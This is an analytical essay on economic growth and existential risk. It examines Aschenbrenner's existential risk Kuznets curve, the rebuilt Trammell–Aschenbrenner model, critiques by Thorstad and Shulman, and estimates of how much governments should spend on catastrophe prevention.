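and then the hazard rate rises whatever society does. Stopping population growth would not help for long, because it would also stop progress in safety and leave the hazard rate stuck at a high level. Cutting consumption year after year could contain the danger, but eventually people would be so poor that they would rather be dead.

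The table shows where long-run survival has a positive probability.

| Scale effect | Fixed share in safety | Best division, γ at most 1 | Best division, γ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε below β | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| ε equal to β | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| ε moderately above β | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| (ε − β)/β at or above αλ/(1−φ) | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

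Aschenbrenner's values of 0.4 for ε and 0.3 for β make (ε − β)/β equal to 0.33. Jones and the economist Paul Romer put αλ/(1−φ) between 0.5 and 2, so survival is possible anywhere in their range. At the bottom of that range, however, raising ε only from 0.4 to 0.46 would make catastrophe certain. Aschenbrenner also cites Bloom and colleagues' finding that new ideas are getting much harder to find, which suggests a value towards the low end.

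A low value reduces the chance of survival even when it doesn't reduce it to zero. The simulation uses 1.8, near the top of the range. With the simulation's other settings, the model's long-run formula gives a hazard rate that falls each year by 0.24 percent of its value at 1.8, but by only 0.03 percent at 0.5. Starting from a hazard rate of 0.1 percent and ignoring everything before the decline, the chance of survival would be about 66 percent at 1.8 and 3 percent at 0.5.

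Aschenbrenner calls the hopeless case "surprisingly possible" but sets it aside because nothing anyone does in such a world can change its long-run fate. This is a sensible reason for someone who cares only about the very long run to act as if the world were not hopeless, but it is not evidence that the world has hope. Even in a doomed world, it would matter a great deal whether the end came in 100 years or in 10,000.

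### The evidence that danger grows with scale

The simulation produces an existential risk Kuznets curve only because ε is greater than β, and Aschenbrenner argues for this with a rough comparison. World output has grown manyfold over the past century, and technological danger arguably has too, since nuclear winter and engineered pandemics were not possible before. Aschenbrenner found no good data on safety spending, but hardly anyone worked on these dangers a century or two ago, so safety's share of output has probably risen. If the hazard rate rose even though that share did not fall, the equation implies that ε is greater than β.

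But nobody has measured the hazard rate. Aschenbrenner supports the claim that it rose by quoting a passage on the Doomsday Clock, which records a panel's judgement. The equation also fits this history badly. The argument assumes that the world before 1945 was safe even though it spent almost nothing on safety, but H^(−β) approaches infinity as H approaches zero, so the equation implies that such a world would have been in extreme danger. It seems more natural to suppose that particular inventions, such as the atomic bomb, changed how dangerous the economy was, and an equation with a fixed ε and β cannot represent that.

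Suppose that output grew a hundredfold while the share spent on safety stayed constant, and that the hazard rate grew tenfold. Then ε − β would have to be 0.5, because 100^0.5 is 10. With β at 0.3, (ε − β)/β would be 1.67, and humanity could survive only if research returns were near the top of the estimated range. With the simulated values, the same growth in output would raise the hazard rate by less than 60 percent. Anyone convinced that risk has grown manyfold should therefore give the hopeless case more weight than it has in the simulation.

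### The simulated curve

For the simulation, Aschenbrenner sets γ at 1.5 and population growth at 1 percent a year. He chooses the remaining parameters so that one year on the path looks roughly like today, with 95 percent of workers in the consumption sector, consumption per person growing by about 1 percent a year, and a hazard rate of about 0.1 percent. That hazard rate is an assumption, though other writers on catastrophic risk often use it as a benchmark.

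The simulated path covers 1,600 years, with today at year 600. The hazard rate starts low and rises with the size of the economy. As people get richer, workers begin moving into safety, and scientists follow later. For a long time this shift only slows the rise. Eventually safety output grows fast enough to outweigh the scale effect, and the hazard rate falls towards zero. Consumption keeps growing throughout, though more slowly than it could.

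In the model, humanity's chance of long-run survival, given that it has survived until today, is 19.3 percent, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.65. This result depends heavily on the assumed hazard rate. Halving that rate at every point would raise the chance of survival to 44 percent, and doubling it would lower the chance to less than 4 percent.

Aschenbrenner then speeds up growth by letting population grow at 2 percent a year for 30 years, which leaves it permanently about 35 percent larger. The hazard rate rises faster at first, and even centuries later an observer would conclude that the extra growth had made the world more dangerous. But it also takes less time for people to become rich enough to want safety, so the curve turns down earlier and the area under it shrinks, which raises the probability of long-run survival to 20.8 percent.

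A rough calculation makes the size of this gain plausible. Faster population growth puts the economy about 30 years ahead of schedule, and skipping 30 years at a hazard rate of 0.1 to 0.2 percent a year would lower cumulative risk by 0.03 to 0.06. The simulated drop is somewhat larger, about 0.075.

A temporary boom has the opposite effect. If population grows at 2 percent for 40 years and then not at all for the next 40, it ends up where it would have been without the boom. In the long run people are no richer and no more careful, but they have lived through a period of extra danger, so the chance of survival falls by about 0.17 percentage points. A temporary slump followed by a full recovery raises the chance of survival slightly.

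In *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, Aschenbrenner sums up the argument for a general audience: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety." In the model, this holds only if γ is above 1, research can overcome the scale effect, and society responds to its wealth by moving people into safety work. If the share of people in safety work stays fixed and ε exceeds β, faster growth raises the hazard rate.

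### A best case, spread over centuries

The draft is more cautious than the article. In it, Aschenbrenner warns that the curve takes hundreds or even thousands of years to unfold, and that the few centuries around today would probably show only rising risk. Economists could test the pollution curve by looking for a fall in pollution, but this prediction is hard to test because the record so far would look much the same if the hazard rate were going to rise forever.

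Aschenbrenner also warns that the simulated society makes the best choices available to an impatient public, and real societies probably don't. Safety from existential catastrophe is a global public good, so each country is tempted to leave the cost to others, as with carbon dioxide. Carl Shulman's main objection to the paper, which a commenter quotes in the 2020 discussion thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, is that it treats policy on existential risk as if the whole world decided together how much danger to accept in return for consumption.

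Aschenbrenner gives two defences of modelling the best allocation. The first is that institutions may come to aim at it over centuries, even if nobody can predict what those institutions will be. The second is that it shows how much safety an impatient public would support if its institutions worked perfectly. The second defence is stronger, but it makes the curve a best case rather than a forecast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's rebuilt model keeps a planner who chooses for everyone, so it still doesn't account for the difference between what such a planner would do and what governments do.

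## Does the argument survive its critics, and does faster growth lower the risk?

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad ranks Aschenbrenner's model among the best arguments for a time of perils but finds it unconvincing. In the model, consumption raises the hazard rate. That fits climate change, where burning fuel does the damage, but people who think extinction is likely mostly fear engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence, and those dangers grow with technological knowledge. Thorstad also doubts that moving workers into safety work would reduce risk much, or that real societies would divide their resources as well as the society in the model does.

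### A model in which technology is the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner rebuilt the model so that technology itself raises the hazard rate. The equations and figures below come from their December 2024 version. As in the pollution example, A is the most that society could consume with its present technology, and x is the share that it does consume. The hazard rate takes the place of pollution:

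hazard rate = constant × A^a × x^b

If technology improves by 1 percent and *x* stays the same, the hazard rate rises by *a* percent. If society cuts *x* by 1 percent, the hazard rate falls by *b* percent. A cut in *x* might pay for something like pandemic detection, or it might reflect the income society loses by banning a dangerous process. Technology advances at a steady rate *g*, and an impatient planner chooses *x*.

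The planner weighs consumption against safety much as society did in the pollution example, except that the benefit of a cut in x is proportional to the hazard rate times the value of the future. At first the planner leaves x at 1, and the hazard rate rises by a × g per year. Later, the planner cuts x just fast enough to keep cost and benefit equal.

The long-run rate of decline follows from that balance. With γ above 1, there is a ceiling on how good a year of life can get, so the value of the future eventually stops growing. The hazard rate must then fall by γ − 1 percent for every 1 percent rise in consumption. Since x is consumption divided by A, the hazard rate is also proportional to A^(a−b) × consumption^b. Both conditions hold only if consumption grows at (b−a)/(b+γ−1) × g, which means that the hazard rate falls at

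(b−a)(γ−1)/(b+γ−1) × g

Trammell and Aschenbrenner set a at 1, b at 2, γ at 1.5 and g at 2 percent. Consumption then grows by 0.8 percent a year in the long run, and the hazard rate falls by 0.4 percent of its value each year. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain, as in the first model.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and treats year 75 as the present. The hazard rate is now about 0.1 percent a year and peaks around year 100. The chance of long-run survival from today is about 65 percent, whereas the first model gave 19 percent with the same hazard rate today. The difference comes from the models' assumptions, not from new evidence about danger. The 65 percent is an illustration rather than a forecast, because they chose some of the values so that the curve would turn near year 100 and be easy to see.

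The simulated planner spends nothing on safety before the peak. A century after the peak, society forgoes about 70 percent of what it could consume. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that the lack of early spending is unappealing, but point out that it disappears if the first safety measures are extremely effective. The later sacrifices are harder to remove from the model because they make the hazard rate fall.

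### Can a richer society buy safety?

The new equation resolves Thorstad's objection about consumption. He also doubts that resources can make us safer, and whether they can now depends on the assumption that b is greater than a.

Suppose technology doubles and society uses all of the gain for safety, so that consumption stays the same and x halves. The hazard rate then halves if a = 1 and b = 2, but rises by about 40 percent if a = 2 and b = 1.5.

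Trammell and Aschenbrenner rule out the second case because survival would then require consumption to shrink towards zero, which they regard as another way for civilisation to end. Faster or slower growth could not change the outcome in that case, which is a good reason to concentrate on the first case when deciding what to do. But this gives no evidence that we are in the first case, so on this point they have assumed Thorstad's objection away.

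Thorstad's example is a large asteroid, which extra workers could not stop with today's technology. Research into deflecting asteroids might help, but the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes extinction risk very seriously, thinks it is a bad idea because the same technology could steer an asteroid towards Earth. But asteroids are a small part of the problem. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that all natural extinction risks together come to less than one in 870,000 a year, roughly a thousandth of the hazard rate they assume for human technology.

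The example matters more as an analogy for biology. In the lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and minister Andrew Leigh observes that better modelling helps people design both vaccines and pathogens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have a partial answer, because x includes bans, which require no new invention, although nearly everyone must obey them. Leigh mentions researchers who assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000 in six months. As such work gets cheaper, a ban has to restrain more people, so whether b exceeds a depends on policing as well as science.

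### Why speed might help

Suppose the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is, so that all risk is state risk, the danger from technology that already exists. Cumulative risk is then the hazard rate at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at every level, so it halves cumulative risk, provided that risk was finite.

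In the 2024 simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology today lets humanity skip ten years of existential risk at slightly more than 0.1 percent a year. This lowers cumulative risk by 0.011 and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. A more gradual acceleration can have a further benefit because people who expect faster growth value the future more, and may protect it more carefully before they become richer.

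If progress stops, the hazard rate stays where it is forever, and catastrophe becomes certain. Slowing progress drastically can also make catastrophe certain, even if technology never stops improving. With the simulation's values, if technology grew as a power of elapsed time instead of exponentially, the power would have to exceed 5 for humanity to have any chance of lasting forever.

A commenter in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that someone at the foot of a very high peak in risk might do better to stay there. Whether this is right depends on how far ahead one looks. If γ were 0.5 and the other values stayed the same, catastrophe would eventually be certain with or without growth. But humanity could expect to last about 1,000 years if growth stopped at today's hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, and only about 200 years if growth raised the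 rate to 0.5 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy when γ is below 1.

The case for speed also requires that acceleration bring forward everything that affects the hazard rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safeguards improve on a fixed schedule, dividing the hazard rate by the square of elapsed time. If dangerous technology grows with the square root of time, cumulative risk is finite. But if people speed up only the technology, so that it grows with time to the power 1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

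Real accelerations may well be unbalanced in this way. Leigh argues that firms and governments capture much of the gain from more powerful technology, whereas the benefits of safeguards spread to rivals and future generations. A general research subsidy could therefore mostly speed up dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

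### When the danger lies in discovery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys whoever discovers it. A commenter in the thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that drawing faster does not change the number of black balls. The commenter also compares the problem to crossing a street in the rain. Running keeps you drier if the rain is falling, but if the drops hung still, you would hit the same number at any speed.

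Transition risk is the danger from developing new technology. To include it, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard rate by the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard rate but halves the time, so cumulative risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard rate for half the time, so cumulative risk doubles. This might happen if laboratories ran so many experiments at once that nobody could learn from one before starting the next.

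When the only danger comes from discovery, a complete halt is the safest path because society never draws the remaining balls. Slowing down only postpones those draws, so it reduces the total risk only if drawing the balls more slowly is safer.

Once the planner has started cutting x, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + b/(γ−1), which is 5 with the values above. The threshold rises from 1 because faster progress prompts more caution. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not rely on the figure of 5. Their equation lets one safety measure cover any number of simultaneous experiments, which is reasonable for monitoring wastewater but not for protective equipment that every laboratory must buy. The simulated planner also has not started cutting x today, so the current threshold is still 1.

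In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for the growth rate that minimises cumulative risk. They conclude in the abstract that this rate is typically positive and may easily be high, and that below it society does not have to trade consumption for safety. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, quotes a passage that explains why the rate can be finite. If risk rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments, faster growth reduces state risk but adds transition risk. The best rate is still above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger.

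This invented example shows how much the mix matters. Suppose ζ is 2, today's hazard rate is 1 percent per century, and policy doesn't change. The table gives the cumulative risk incurred while making the technological progress that would take a century at today's speed.

| Speed of progress | 80% of today's hazard is state risk | 20% of today's hazard is state risk |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 1.7% | 0.8% |
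| Today's | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Twice today's | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Four times today's | 1.0% | 3.3% |

The safest speed is twice today's in the first column and half today's in the second. A commenter defending the first model in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* guessed that halting growth would lower a hazard rate of 1 percent per century to 0.8 percent, on the grounds that existing nuclear stockpiles and climate instability are more dangerous than current research. That guess matches the first column. Another commenter thought current technology posed little risk, which favours the second. Nobody has measured how much of the risk comes from existing technology and how much from new research. 2PM concludes that speed is the only way to reduce exposure to danger, but the safest growth rate could be above zero and still lower than today's.

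### Who makes the planner's choices?

All the results that rely on policy still assume a single planner for the whole world. Thorstad emphasizes the free-rider problem, which Aschenbrenner had already conceded.

The rebuilt model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose the world consisted of twenty equal countries, each weighing its own consumption against the loss of only its own people. Each would give safety a twentieth of the weight that the planner gives it. With the 2024 equations and values, safety measures would start about a century later, after the hazard rate had passed 1 percent a year, and the chance of long-run survival would drop from 65 percent to a few percent. Faster growth would still help, since the countries would still want more safety as they got richer.

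Governments may be neglecting even their own citizens' interests. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even without special concern for the distant future.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that the best policy would be to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year. This baseline assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years and that spending could remove half of it. It also uses the value American agencies place on a life, about $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption. Across many simulations with other assumptions, the best level of spending averages above 8 percent of GDP and is at least 1 percent in most cases. Spending is not worthwhile when the risk is low and the available measures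 are ineffective.

The 15.8 percent figure looks like a mistake. Jones estimates that removing all of the removable risk is worth about 60 percent of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years would cost 158 percent. The model seems to compare the value of life, measured in single years of consumption, with spending measured in ten-year periods. The baseline could justify spending at most about 6 percent of GDP a year, and only if the money removed nearly all of the removable risk. How much to spend therefore depends heavily on how well the spending works, which nobody knows.

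Actual spending is tiny by comparison. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the relevant effort because it omits both the income lost to regulation and the measures that also protect against smaller disasters. They accept that bad policy could overturn their result, but argue that slower growth would be safer only if the policy failure were severe and lasting.

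Competition between states could be such a failure. Carl Shulman pointed out in forum comments on the first model that a planner for the whole world would build no nuclear weapons, because nobody would pay to detonate them. States build them because they fear one another. Another commenter replied that impatience matters more than national self-interest. If Americans cared equally about everyone alive, the commenter said, they might pay ten times as much for safety, but they would pay vastly more if they cared equally about future generations. Shulman answered that caring about the distant future also makes winning more important. During the American nuclear monopoly, some scientists advocated a preventive war because they feared lasting totalitarianism.

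Shulman's objection goes deeper than free-riding. In these models, growth makes people safer because extra consumption matters less to them as they get richer. But avoiding conquest remains as important to a country as it gets richer, and may become more important. If states take risks with dangerous technology to stay ahead of their rivals, getting richer won't necessarily make them stop, and faster progress gives them more such technology to compete with.

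Treaties and regulation would have to do that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since growth lowers risk in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. They cite the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto as a possible example of the view that society should never give up much consumption for safety. People who want faster growth but oppose the regulation that should follow it cannot use the existential risk Kuznets curve to support their position.
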